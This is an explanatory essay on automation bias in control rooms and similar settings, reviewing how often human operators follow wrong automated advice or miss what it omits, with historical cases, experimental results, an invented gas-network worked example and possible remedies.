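# Automation bias in operational monitoring, and how to measure what AI advice causes

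## Operators, automated advice and the two questions an evaluation must answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying pilots, but it can arise wherever a person uses a computer to help watch a running system, such as a power grid, pipeline, airspace, computer network or hospital ward. That person, the *operator*, chooses whether to act on a signal from that system, investigate it or dismiss it. Each such choice is a *monitoring decision*. Increasingly, operators have an *adviser*, an automated or AI system that recommends a decision but leaves the final say to them.

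Electricity grid operators already use automated advice. Wind and solar output is volatile, so lines overload more often and safety margins shrink. Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster, in *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*, describe AI tools that give recommendations to grid operators, among them GridOptions at the transmission company TenneT. Security teams use comparable tools to triage alerts, picking out the few that deserve a person's time. The American and Australian cyber-security agencies, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, warn in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* that models of an industrial process can drift over time. A tool's error rate may therefore change in the year after purchase.

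### Alarms, recommendations and automatic actions

An alarm reports a condition, such as a pressure below a set limit, but the operator still has to work out the cause and choose a response. A recommendation proposes a response ("isolate this section", "dismiss"), which the operator can refuse. An automatic action, such as closing a valve, happens without waiting for the operator. If an adviser flags only trouble, the absence of a flag amounts to a recommendation to do nothing.

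Which of these a plant can use depends largely on how much time there is to respond. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that a failure that unfolds within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs to build. She would also automate shutdown where it is simple and inexpensive. Manual shutdown works only if the process can keep running for several minutes while the operator finds out what is happening. Advice therefore suits decisions that can wait a little and that are too expensive, or depend too much on context, to hand over entirely to a machine.

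### Where the idea came from

Bainbridge's paper is mostly about the work left to people once engineers have automated everything they know how to automate. People still have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. She argues that automation makes both jobs harder.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may have lost this skill, yet has to take over just when something unusual is wrong. The operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has been monitoring an automatic system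 lacks this knowledge when trouble starts.

Bainbridge cited vigilance studies going back to 1950 for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm must therefore do the monitoring, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators must also check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes them better or faster than the operators do. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because operators cannot retrace how the computer reached a decision in real time and can judge only whether the decision looks acceptable.

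She also argued that an operator who follows a computer's advice reacts more slowly than one who works out the sequence of actions unaided, and gets no practice in thinking. If the computer uses methods the operator cannot follow, an operator who disagrees with it cannot find the step where their reasoning diverges. Her argument draws mainly on experience in process plants and cockpits, with some support from other people's studies. She predicts that people will check automation badly, but does not measure how badly.

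Researchers first measured automation bias in cockpits. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) described it as the errors people make when they use automated cues as a shortcut instead of vigilantly seeking information, and reported signs of it in pilots' own accounts, in flight simulators and among students. Two years later, *Automation Bias*, a simulator study of airline-type cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, still called it "a recently documented factor". The term has since spread well beyond aviation, and its meaning has loosened. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy brief by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), defines it as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system.

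The choice of definition affects how automation bias can be measured. An evaluator can apply "over-rely" only after establishing how much reliance would have been right. The older definition describes how the person reached the decision. It suits an evaluation better if it is changed slightly to separate the tendency from the errors, because an operator can accept advice unchecked all week and make no errors if the advice happens to be right.

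### The errors, with a case of each

The British Post Office scandal clearly shows the tendency to accept a system's output instead of weighing the evidence, although it involved neither AI nor a control room. A faulty accounting system reported shortfalls at local branches, and the Post Office's reliance on it led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. According to Kahn and colleagues, people accepted the system's errors despite substantial evidence against them, and preferred to believe that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud.

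An *omission error* is a failure to notice a problem because the adviser did not flag it. On 14 August 2003, the control-room alarm at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working, and operators did not know that three high-voltage lines had gone out of service after touching trees. They took no action that might have contained the outage, which left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. Although the tool that failed was an alarm rather than an adviser, the error was similar because the operators took silence to mean that nothing was wrong.

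*Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. A likely case occurred on the same afternoon. NERC, the North American grid-reliability body, records in its final report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), that the operators received no new alarms after 14:14 and took more than 90 minutes to begin to suspect the alarm processor. Bainbridge had raised the question of who watches the alarm twenty years earlier. Missing the line failures was an omission error, while not checking why there were no new alarms may have been complacency. Whether it strictly counts depends on how often such processors failed and how unusual it would have been to see no new alarms on a normal August day.

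A *commission error* is following a wrong recommendation. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research programme, describes a laboratory example. Students flew a simplified flight simulation in which an automated aid announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told them that the gauges were always accurate but the aid was not. Six times, the aid directed a response that the gauges or the map contradicted, and the students followed it most of the time.

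Neither kind of error proves bias by itself. People miss things without any adviser, and an operator who checks every available instrument may still follow wrong advice because nothing on the screen exposed it. To address the first problem, Skitka gave half of her students no aid and compared how often the two groups missed the same events. To address the second, her gauges were reliable and in plain view, so students who checked them could see when the advice was wrong.

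*Reliance* is how far an operator's decisions depend on the advice. *Over-reliance* means depending on it more than would give the best decisions. Kahn and colleagues describe the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, in which investigators found that the driver had been watching a film and had ignored repeated alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Autopilot steers as well as advises, so this example is less apt than one from a control room. *Under-reliance* means depending on the advice too little. For example, in July 2010 a pipe operated by the Canadian company Enbridge ruptured at Marshall, Michigan. Control room staff attributed the alarms to column separation, in which a pocket of vapour breaks the column of liquid in the line. According to Canada's pipeline regulator, the National Energy Board, the company misread a series of alarms over the next 17 hours,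 departed from its approved procedures and twice tried to restart the line. The company learned of the rupture from a telephone call.

The operators had reason to doubt the first alarm. The line had gone through three column separations in the previous twelve months, the latest about a month before the rupture. In Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, the pipeline-safety expert Kuprewicz estimated that 99 in 100 leak alarms are false. At that rate, an operator who dismisses an alarm will nearly always be right. Doubting the first alarm was a smaller mistake than holding to the harmless explanation while the alarms kept coming.

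Complacency and automation bias overlap, and some researchers would not separate them at all. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey treat them as different manifestations of the same phenomena, both centred on attention. It is still useful for an evaluator to record how often operators check separately from what they decide after checking, because these are different observations.

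### Two questions

A company that installs an automated adviser and wants to know whether it was a good idea has two questions to answer, though people tend to ask only one. The deference question is whether operators follow the advice more than they should. The outcome question is whether the advice changes how many faults operators catch, how many crews they send out unnecessarily, or how long gas escapes.

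To answer the deference question, an evaluation must compare the operator's decision with the best decision given the evidence available to the operator. A high rate of agreement with the adviser doesn't answer the question, because operators should agree with a good adviser most of the time.

Answering the outcome question requires a comparison with something that did not happen. Suppose the pressure drops at three in the morning, the screen shows the recommendation "dismiss", the operator dismisses the event, and a main leaks until daybreak. Whether the advice caused the long leak depends on what would have happened to the same event, with the same operator on the same night, if the screen had shown no recommendation. The event has two *potential outcomes*, the result with the advice shown and the result with it hidden, but only one of them occurs. The effect of the advice on that event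 is the difference between the two. If the operator would have dismissed the pressure drop anyway, the advice had no effect, even though it was wrong and the operator followed it.

In real studies, the two questions have had different answers. In Skitka's experiment, students with an aid missed far more of the events on which it stayed silent, but they handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, against about 84 for students without one. They deferred too much but did better overall because the aid was right so often. Bainbridge mentions the opposite result, reported by Ephrath in 1980. Operators in that study did not defer too much, but the system performed worse with computer aiding because they went on making the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

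### An invented gas-network control room

In an invented example, 24 operators in a gas-network control room handle 40,000 anomaly events a year. Of these, 800 are real faults and the other 39,200 are sensor glitches, maintenance work and harmless fluctuations. The adviser recommends "act" on 90% of the faults and 5% of the other events. Operators without advice act on 80% of the faults and 10% of the other events.

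The adviser flags 720 faults, misses 80, and raises 1,960 false flags. Unaided operators catch 640 faults, miss 160, and act needlessly 3,920 times. The adviser makes fewer errors of both kinds, but only about 27% of its "act" recommendations concern a real fault. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because the adviser is right on about 95% of events, while dismissing every event would be right 98% of the time and catch no faults.

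The example also assumes that the operators' errors are independent of the adviser's. Operators miss one in five real faults whether or not the adviser catches them, and they take false actions on the same share of other events whether or not the adviser is wrong about them. Errors in real control rooms are probably not independent, since a faint fault is hard for everyone to detect, so the adviser would catch fewer of the faults that operators miss. If the errors are independent, the events of the invented year divide as follows.

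| Invented control room, one year | Real faults | Other events |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adviser recommends "act"; unaided operator would act | 576 | 196 |
| Adviser recommends "act"; unaided operator would not | 144 | 1,764 |
| Adviser recommends "dismiss"; unaided operator would act | 64 | 3,724 |
| Adviser recommends "dismiss"; unaided operator would not act | 16 | 33,516 |
| Total | 800 | 39,200 |

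Advice can change a decision for better or worse only in the two middle rows, where operator and adviser would disagree.

Now suppose the operators decide as they did before, except that they take a second look at the pressure and flow readings whenever they are about to dismiss an event and the adviser recommends "act". They would do this 1,908 times a year, or about five times a day for the whole room. If the second look always gives the right answer, they catch 144 more faults, 784 instead of 640, with no extra false actions. The advice has then changed outcomes a great deal without anyone following it further than the evidence justified.

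Operators can also defer to an adviser without changing the outcome. For example, an operator might wrongly dismiss a rupture on the adviser's recommendation, but an automatic valve closes in time, as it would have done anyway. Yearly totals can also stay the same without a backstop. Suppose the company had bought a weaker adviser, with the same error rates as the operators and errors still independent of theirs, and the operators stopped looking at their instruments and copied it. They would still catch 640 faults a year and act needlessly 3,920 times. They would also be relying on the adviser too much, because they would be ignoring evidence as good as the adviser's own and losing the chance to look again wherever the two disagreed.

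Operators who copied the advice would catch the same total number of faults as before, but not all the same ones. Of the 640 faults they caught, they would have caught 512 without advice and missed the other 128. They would also now miss 128 faults that they used to catch. An evaluator who compared only the yearly totals would report no effect, although the advice had changed what happened to 256 of the 800 faults.

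## How often operators follow wrong advice or miss what it omits

In a working control room, nobody knows at the time which recommendations are wrong, and sometimes nobody ever finds out. Most figures on wrong advice therefore come from simulators, where the experimenter chooses the fault and the adviser's recommendations. Typically the adviser gives correct recommendations for a while, then one that the instrument readings contradict. The experimenter counts how many people follow it and, in the better experiments, how many people without an adviser make the same mistake.

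Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe two older ideas that shaped these experiments. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh wrote about complacency in people who supervise an automatic process. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick pointed out that a person can make a commission error either by never looking at the evidence against the advice or by looking at it and discounting it. To tell which happened, an experimenter has to record what people look at as well as what they decide.

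### Wrong diagnoses in a simulated process plant

Manzey's team did this with 56 engineering students and a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system automatically kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits until something broke, such as a valve or a sensor, and a master alarm came on. The student then had to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected subsystem by hand during the one-minute repair. Tank levels, flows and graphs appeared only when the student clicked on them, and disappeared after ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough to identify most faults. The task is closer to control-room work than most laboratory tasks are, although the students had learned it in one session of four and a half hours.

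Fourteen students worked without an adviser throughout, and the other 42 had one that named the fault. For some of the 42 it also listed the actions to take, and for others it carried out those actions once the student agreed. The experimenters warned all 42 that the adviser was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Over three 40-minute blocks, the adviser diagnosed 18 faults correctly and one wrongly. Eighteen of the 42 students (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without an adviser diagnosed the same fault correctly. With so few students, the true rate of following the wrong diagnosis could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 58%, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups.

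According to the click records, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, and the other seven had skipped part of the check. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace. A company that audited its operators by logging which screens they opened would have concluded that those 11 students had checked the diagnosis properly.

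The adviser still helped on balance. When it was right, students using it diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, compared with about 91% for students working alone. Over all 19 faults, that comes to roughly 18.6 correct diagnoses per student with the adviser and 17.3 without it. Whether a plant would accept this trade-off depends on how serious the fault is that the adviser gets wrong.

In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 88 students the most automated version of the adviser and varied their experience with it. Of the 44 who had never seen it fail, nine (20%) followed a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail once at the start. Within the group that had seen no failures, students did not follow the wrong diagnosis more often after a longer run of correct ones. Six of 22 followed it after five correct diagnoses, and three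 of 22 after twenty. These numbers are small, and twenty diagnoses in two hours is very little experience, so the result is weak evidence about control room operators who have used an adviser for a year.

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI adviser in a simulated control room. The adviser detected anomalies in an industrial process and recommended responses. It improved operators' performance and reduced their mental workload, but the paper also reported that operators may become less aware of the state of the plant as they come to depend on the guidance. Operators who have lost track of the plant would find it harder to notice a wrong recommendation. This finding therefore fits the older experiments, though it is not a count of how often operators followed wrong recommendations.

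### Silence and false alerts

The life-support experiments measured commission errors. A medical experiment gives separate figures for omission errors, though prescribing differs from watching a running system. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees to enter prescriptions for nine invented patients. Each patient's list included one medicine that the student should not have prescribed, for example because of an allergy, a wrong dose or a clash with another drug. For three patients, the software gave no warnings. For another three, it flagged the harmful medicine. For the other three, it gave no warning about the harmful medicine and flagged a safe one. Students could open a standard drug reference at any time, and the experimenters told them always to check alerts against it.

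| Share of scenarios in which students erred | No support | Correct support | Incorrect support |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prescribed the harmful medicine (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe medicine (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct support cut omission errors by about 41 percentage points, and incorrect support raised them by about 29. How often support must be correct to reduce errors depends on the type of error. If it is correct in a share *r* of scenarios, students miss the harmful medicine in 8.3*r* + 77.8(1 − *r*) per cent of them, which is below the unaided 49.1% once *r* exceeds about 0.41. They make commission errors, or needless refusals, in 5.3*r* + 64.3(1 − *r*) per cent, which is below the unaided 7.4% only when *r* exceeds about 0.96. Support that is wrong more often than right could therefore still reduce omission errors, but support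 that is right nine times in ten would lead to more needless refusals than students make unaided.

The calculation assumes that people respond to each alert the same way regardless of how reliable the adviser is, which is doubtful. In this experiment, the support was wrong in half of the scenarios where it appeared, although the students had been told it was highly accurate. The figure for omission errors may also overstate the effect of a missing alert alone, because a student who had just removed the medicine with the false alert could easily have believed the problem was solved and stopped looking.

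Applying these percentages to a control room requires even more caution. The prescription lists did not change while the students reviewed them, as conditions in a control room can. Most of the students also rated their own knowledge of medicines as only fair, and unaided they missed half of the errors. Experienced operators who know their network would presumably miss fewer, so correct advice would have fewer misses to prevent, and wrong advice could turn more correct decisions into errors.

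To illustrate how the two kinds of error combine, suppose that operators in the invented gas-network control room respond to advice in the same proportions as the students. Correct support eliminated 83% of the students' misses, so the operators would catch 120 of the 144 faults that the adviser flags and they would have missed on their own. When the support wrongly flagged nothing, the students missed 56% of what they would otherwise have caught, so the operators would miss 36 of the 64 faults that they would have caught on their own and the adviser misses. In total they would catch 724 faults a year instead of 640, a net gain of 84 that hides the 36 lost to automation bias. They would also act needlessly on about 1,080 harmless events that they would have dismissed without the adviser.

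Whether people follow wrong advice or miss what it omits also depends on which mistakes they have seen the adviser make. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, had 68 people monitor simulated drones with the help of a collision-avoidance aid. According to Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, one version of the aid was always right and the others were right 70% of the time, with some of these prone to false alarms and some to misses. Participants heeded warnings more when the aid was prone to misses, and trusted the absence of a warning more when it was prone to false alarms.

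Much of this is sensible, because a warning deserves more trust when the aid rarely raises false alarms. In the invented control room, 73% of the adviser's "act" recommendations are false, while only 80 of its 37,320 "dismiss" recommendations are wrong, about one in 470. Operators there would have good reason to doubt the "act" recommendations and trust the "dismiss" ones, but that trust would hurt them on the 80 faults the adviser wrongly dismisses. Yamani himself regards error rates of about 30% as unrealistically high, and people would have far fewer chances to learn caution at an error rate of one in 470 than they did in the drone experiment.

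### Good advice refused

People also make mistakes by rejecting good advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), psychology students steered a simulated ship as it approached another. An aid recommended turning left, turning right or, occasionally, staying on course. The students had eight seconds to choose and saw a score after each encounter.

In the first of two experiments, 72 students each received 32 recommendations to turn, of which 28 were correct. They followed the correct ones 72% of the time and the wrong ones 68% of the time, so the average student refused about eight correct recommendations and accepted about three wrong ones. Students passed closer to the other ship when they refused correct advice, at an average distance of 32 pixels on the screen, compared with 61 when they followed it.

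The students often had a reason to refuse advice, because they had learned that a ship should pass behind the other one, which usually means turning right. They followed correct advice to turn right more often than correct advice to turn left (82% against 61%). Operators with a written procedure may also be less likely to follow advice that departs from it.

In the second experiment, 56 students used an aid that was right on 24 of its 32 recommendations to turn. This time the students followed 75.3% of the correct recommendations and 56.6% of the wrong ones, so they seem to have noticed some of the errors. They still made more mistakes by refusing correct recommendations (about six each) than by following wrong ones (four or five each).

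The 56.6% is weaker evidence for automation bias than it looks, because the study had no group without an aid and a student choosing between left and right at random would have agreed with wrong advice half of the time. The researchers also placed the aid's errors on the harder encounters, where students generally followed it less, so the gap between 75.3% and 56.6% reflects the difficulty of the encounters as well as students' detection of errors.

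The reported results are also somewhat inconsistent. Students followed wrong advice 46% of the time for left turns and 54% for right turns, and no weighted average of those rates gives the overall figure of 56.6%. More seriously, students who followed the wrong advice passed farther from the other ship (56 to 58 pixels) than students who rejected it (about 21). Either the paper has the two groups the wrong way round, or the advice that the researchers scored as wrong was not the more dangerous course. The experiment is better evidence that people reject good advice than of how often they follow wrong advice.

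Other researchers have found the same reluctance. Pharmer and colleagues cite work by Bartlett and McCarley in which people relied more on a diagnostic aid when it was more reliable, but not by as much as the extra reliability warranted. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews several experiments in which people underestimated how reliable an imperfect aid was. It also cites an experiment by Rieger and Manzey in which people working with an aid did worse than the aid would have done alone. Over-reliance and under-reliance can therefore occur in the same control room, and even in the same operator, who may not check for problems when the adviser flags nothing, yet dispute the flags it does raise.

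### Professionals and students

Nearly all the figures so far come from students. Professionals have more knowledge to help them contradict an adviser and more practice in trusting their own judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology professionals, most of them with over 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, then did so again two weeks later with an AI system's estimates in view. Those estimates were unscripted and came from a working model, which detected cells very accurately on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

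The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a laboratory needs for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, or 7%, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side, where the AI system's estimate also fell. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong alone switched to the right side, again in agreement with the AI system. The experts' estimates still moved closer to the true percentage on average, so how the advice scores depends on which measure an evaluator uses.

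Comparing this 7% rate with the 43% of engineering students is unfair, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI system was right and those in which the expert was wrong to begin with, and neither kind could have produced a harmful switch. The rate must have been higher among assessments in which the expert started out right and the advice was wrong. But some of the 38 switches might have happened without any advice, since people who estimate a percentage by eye will not give the same answer two weeks apart. No group made both estimates unaided, so this variation was not measured separately.

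In the pathology experiment, more experienced experts tended to give the advice less weight. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), the experts averaged about 0.5, and the score was about 0.06 lower with each step up through four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a 2005 study by Dreiseitl and Binder in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis when a decision aid disagreed.

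Relying less on advice does not necessarily mean judging it better. The pathologists seemed reluctant to accept any suggestion, right or wrong, that contradicted their first estimate. An experienced operator who discounts all advice equally will make fewer commission errors but will also benefit less from good advice.

Professional training doesn't make people immune either. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or tail. Pilots made considerably more right decisions with a correct aid than with none. With a wrong aid they did worse than with none, mainly because they followed it even though it contradicted how they could feel the aircraft behaving. The harm was greater when the aid recommended a response than when it only reported where the ice was. Among the engineering students, by contrast, the version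 that only named the fault misled about as many people as the versions that went further, but 14 students per version were too few to reveal anything but a very large difference.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found the same disagreement in newer research on AI advice. Even among studies where the system offers a single suggestion and the person decides, some report automation bias in experts and others do not. They also criticise the field for testing too few of the people who will use these systems. On this evidence, experience probably weakens deference, but it is unclear by how much, because none of the experiments described here gave professionals and lay people the same wrong advice on the same task.

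### Why the percentages cannot be averaged

The table shows why it would be meaningless to average these results into a claim that people follow wrong advice about half of the time.

| Experiment | How often the adviser was right | Wrong advice followed | Share of what | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 19 faults | 43% | People, one decision each | 7% of people without an adviser got the same fault wrong |
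| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 5 of 6 or 20 of 21 faults | 20% | People who had never seen it fail | 4.5% of people who had seen it fail |
| Lyell and colleagues, silence | Half of aided scenarios | 78% | Scenarios | 49% without support |
| Lyell and colleagues, false alerts | Half of aided scenarios | 64% | Scenarios | 7% without support |
| Pharmer and colleagues, first experiment | 28 of 32 turns | 68% | Wrong recommendations | 72% of correct recommendations followed |
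| Pharmer and colleagues, second experiment | 24 of 32 turns | 57% | Wrong recommendations | 75% of correct recommendations followed |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Accurate on about half of the images | 7% | All assisted assessments | Each expert's own earlier estimate |

The raw error rates misrank the experiments by the harm the software caused. The rate was 78% when the prescribing software gave no warning and 43% when the advice was a wrong diagnosis of the life-support system. But the medical students missed half of the harmful medicines without any software, while almost none of the engineering students misdiagnosed the fault unaided. The increase over the unaided rate was about 29 percentage points for the missing warnings and 36 for the wrong diagnosis. The ship experiments had no unaided group, so this increase cannot be calculated for them.

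The rate varies even within a single task. In two earlier experiments with a similar life-support simulation, Bahner and colleagues found that 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. In an earlier study with the ship simulation, students followed wrong advice 85% of the time, before Pharmer's team changed how the aid weighed the rules of the road and told students about it. Small changes in what people know about an adviser, or in how clearly the instrument readings conflict with its advice, can change the rate more than any difference between industries.

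Researchers also decide whose errors to count. Zhang and colleagues had 36 students sort shapes with an aid that was right 82% of the time. They excluded four of the students for being wrong, on the difficult shapes, more than half of the time when the aid was wrong. They took this as a sign that the four were not engaging with the task. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of how efficiently people process information, but a study of automation bias needs to keep operators who have stopped engaging and simply accept the advice.

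The choice of denominator alone can make the same result look alarming or negligible. In the invented control room where operators respond like the medical students, the adviser fails to flag 80 faults. The operators miss 52 of them, including 16 they would have missed anyway, so the adviser's silence caused the other 36 misses. An evaluator could truthfully describe this same behaviour by reporting that operators missed 65% of the unflagged faults, or that the adviser's silence made them miss 56% of the unflagged faults they would otherwise have caught, made them miss 4.5% of all real faults, or changed the decision for the worse on 0.09% of all events.

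## Why operators defer, and what reduces it

In Manzey's first experiment, some of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped readings that contradicted it, but 11 had opened all of those readings. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) defines weak automation bias as following advice without checking it, and strong automation bias as following it after attending to evidence against it. Getting operators to look at more readings can help only with the weak kind.

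It is often hard to tell which kind has occurred. Someone can open a screen without taking in what it shows, so some of the 11 students may have barely processed the readings. Jovchevski and colleagues note that researchers have little evidence on whether people who make commission errors discount the contrary evidence or just neglect it.

### Attention moved to other tasks

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey trace complacency to how people divide their attention. Operators with several tasks favour the ones they must do by hand and neglect the automated one. An experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) fits this account. People with several tasks were most complacent about an aid whose reliability was high and constant, but the aid's reliability made no difference when they had nothing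 else to do. In eye-tracking studies, operators who missed the automation's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed what it was doing.

Merritt and colleagues cite two attempts to eliminate complacency by putting the monitoring display in the centre, where operators were already looking, and both failed. People can evidently stop attending to something directly in front of them, so giving the adviser's evidence a larger window in a control room is unlikely to solve the problem.

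Another remedy is to hand the task back to the operator from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this as a well-established way to prevent complacency and reproduces the effect in a computer model of human performance. But operators lose good advice during the manual periods. In the invented gas-network control room, advice leads operators to catch 84 more faults a year if they respond to it as Lyell's medical students did. Hiding it on a random tenth of events would lose about eight of those catches. To make up for that, the manual periods would have to prevent about a quarter of the misses that operators make on the other nine-tenths because the adviser is silent.

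Divided attention cannot be the whole explanation. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found automation bias among people doing a single task, such as reading heart traces or looking for cancer in scans. People also differ in their attitudes to monitoring. Merritt's team asked 475 online workers how often they would check an automated system in various imagined situations, and their answers correlated moderately (0.42) with their attitudes to monitoring. The team did not observe the workers monitoring a system, so the questionnaire is not yet a sound basis for choosing operators.

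### A long run of correct advice

Operators are more likely to be complacent when an aid is highly reliable, but making the aid less reliable does not eliminate complacency. In one experiment that Merritt and colleagues describe, people noticed more of an aid's failures when it failed more often, but they still noticed fewer than people working by hand.

People can also trust an aid highly before they have used it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which most participants expected an automated aid to perform much better than a human one.

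In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues let people get used to correct advice in a simulated process-control task, then gave them either wrong advice or none. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy much more than missing advice did. Withholding an uncertain recommendation may therefore do less harm than giving it, if operators can tell "no recommendation" from "nothing wrong".

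The remedy aimed at this cause is to let operators see the adviser fail during training. In Manzey's second experiment, students who had seen the aid fail once were less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis than those who had not, although chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey similarly found in *Misuse of automation* that an aid's failures affected people more strongly than its successes.

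Operators may apply what they learn from a failure only to failures of the same kind. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people on a process-control simulation with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced missed alarms in training, while the experimenters only told the others that failures might occur. Experiencing missed alarms made people check for themselves more and reduced their omission errors, but they followed wrong diagnoses as readily as the others did. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest effect on commission errors. Still, a company that wants operators to question both an aid's silence and its recommendations should include both missed alarms and wrong recommendations in training.

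Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. In these experiments, seeing failures reduced errors but did not eliminate them, which is consistent with that conclusion. Manzey's students received the wrong diagnosis in the same session as the earlier failure, so the experiment did not test whether the benefit would last through months of correct advice.

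### Frequent false alarms

False alarms make operators less likely to defer. Each one takes time to investigate and gives them more reason to think that an alarm usually means nothing. The design of an alert can also irritate them. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested software that marks possible growths during bowel examinations. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing but did not mind the boxes it drew on the screen, although false markings could be tiring.

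An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth obeying. In the invented control room, the adviser's "act" recommendations include 1,960 false ones and 720 correct ones. Following them all is worthwhile if missing a fault costs more than 1,960 ÷ 720, or about 2.7, times as much as acting needlessly. If 99 alarms in 100 were false, missing a fault would have to cost more than 99 times as much. An operator who considers only how often the alarm is right will dismiss it in both cases, even when a missed fault costs hundreds of times as much as sending a crew.

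Seeing an adviser fail can make operators too sceptical. Jovchevski and colleagues cite work by Dietvorst and colleagues on *algorithm aversion*, in which people who have watched an algorithm make mistakes avoid its advice even though it outperforms human judgement. Merritt and colleagues report that trust fell further after an error among people who believed that automation either works perfectly or does not work at all. Training that shows failures should therefore include the adviser's actual error rates, so that operators do not mistake a few staged failures for its normal performance. Engineers can also reduce false alarms by setting a higher threshold for flagging an event, but the adviser will then miss more faults.

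### The cost of checking

Skitka and her colleagues thought saving effort explained automation bias better than any belief in the machine's authority. Jovchevski and colleagues recount that such beliefs strongly predicted compliance in an early experiment where contrary information was easy to see. When information was harder to get, vigilance and willingness to make an effort mattered more.

Suppose that checking a recommendation in the invented control room takes two minutes and always exposes a wrong one. The adviser recommends "dismiss" 37,320 times a year and is wrong in 80 of those cases. Checking every dismissal would take 1,244 hours, or about 15.5 hours for each fault found. If a better display reduced the check to 20 seconds, the total would fall to 207 hours, or 2.6 hours per fault.

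Results have been discouraging for the use of explanations to speed up checking. An explanation can make a recommendation sound reasonable without making it easier to check. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, some recent studies found that explanations did not consistently stop people from accepting wrong suggestions. Vered and colleagues reported in 2023 that explanations sometimes made people accept more of them. In an earlier experiment by Dzindolet's team, people trusted an aid more after being told why it might make mistakes, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

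An explanation may work better if it points to something the operator can verify. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend *rebutting defeaters*, messages that give the evidence against a recommendation. In a gas-network control room, the screen might show the recommendation "dismiss: matches scheduled maintenance" and add that flow at the next station has not recovered as it normally would. They offer this as a design proposal and report no trial of how many errors it prevents. They also warn that too many messages could overload operators, who might then ignore them or treat them as a formality.

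Showing the adviser's confidence in each recommendation could instead direct checking to those most likely to be wrong. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias tends to increase when recommendations come without an indication of confidence. Suppose the adviser in the invented control room could mark 5% of its "dismiss" recommendations as doubtful, and this group contained 60 of the 80 wrong ones. Operators could check the group in 62 hours, or about one hour per fault. But if the adviser reported high confidence in its wrong recommendations, the display would steer operators away from the faults they most needed to find.

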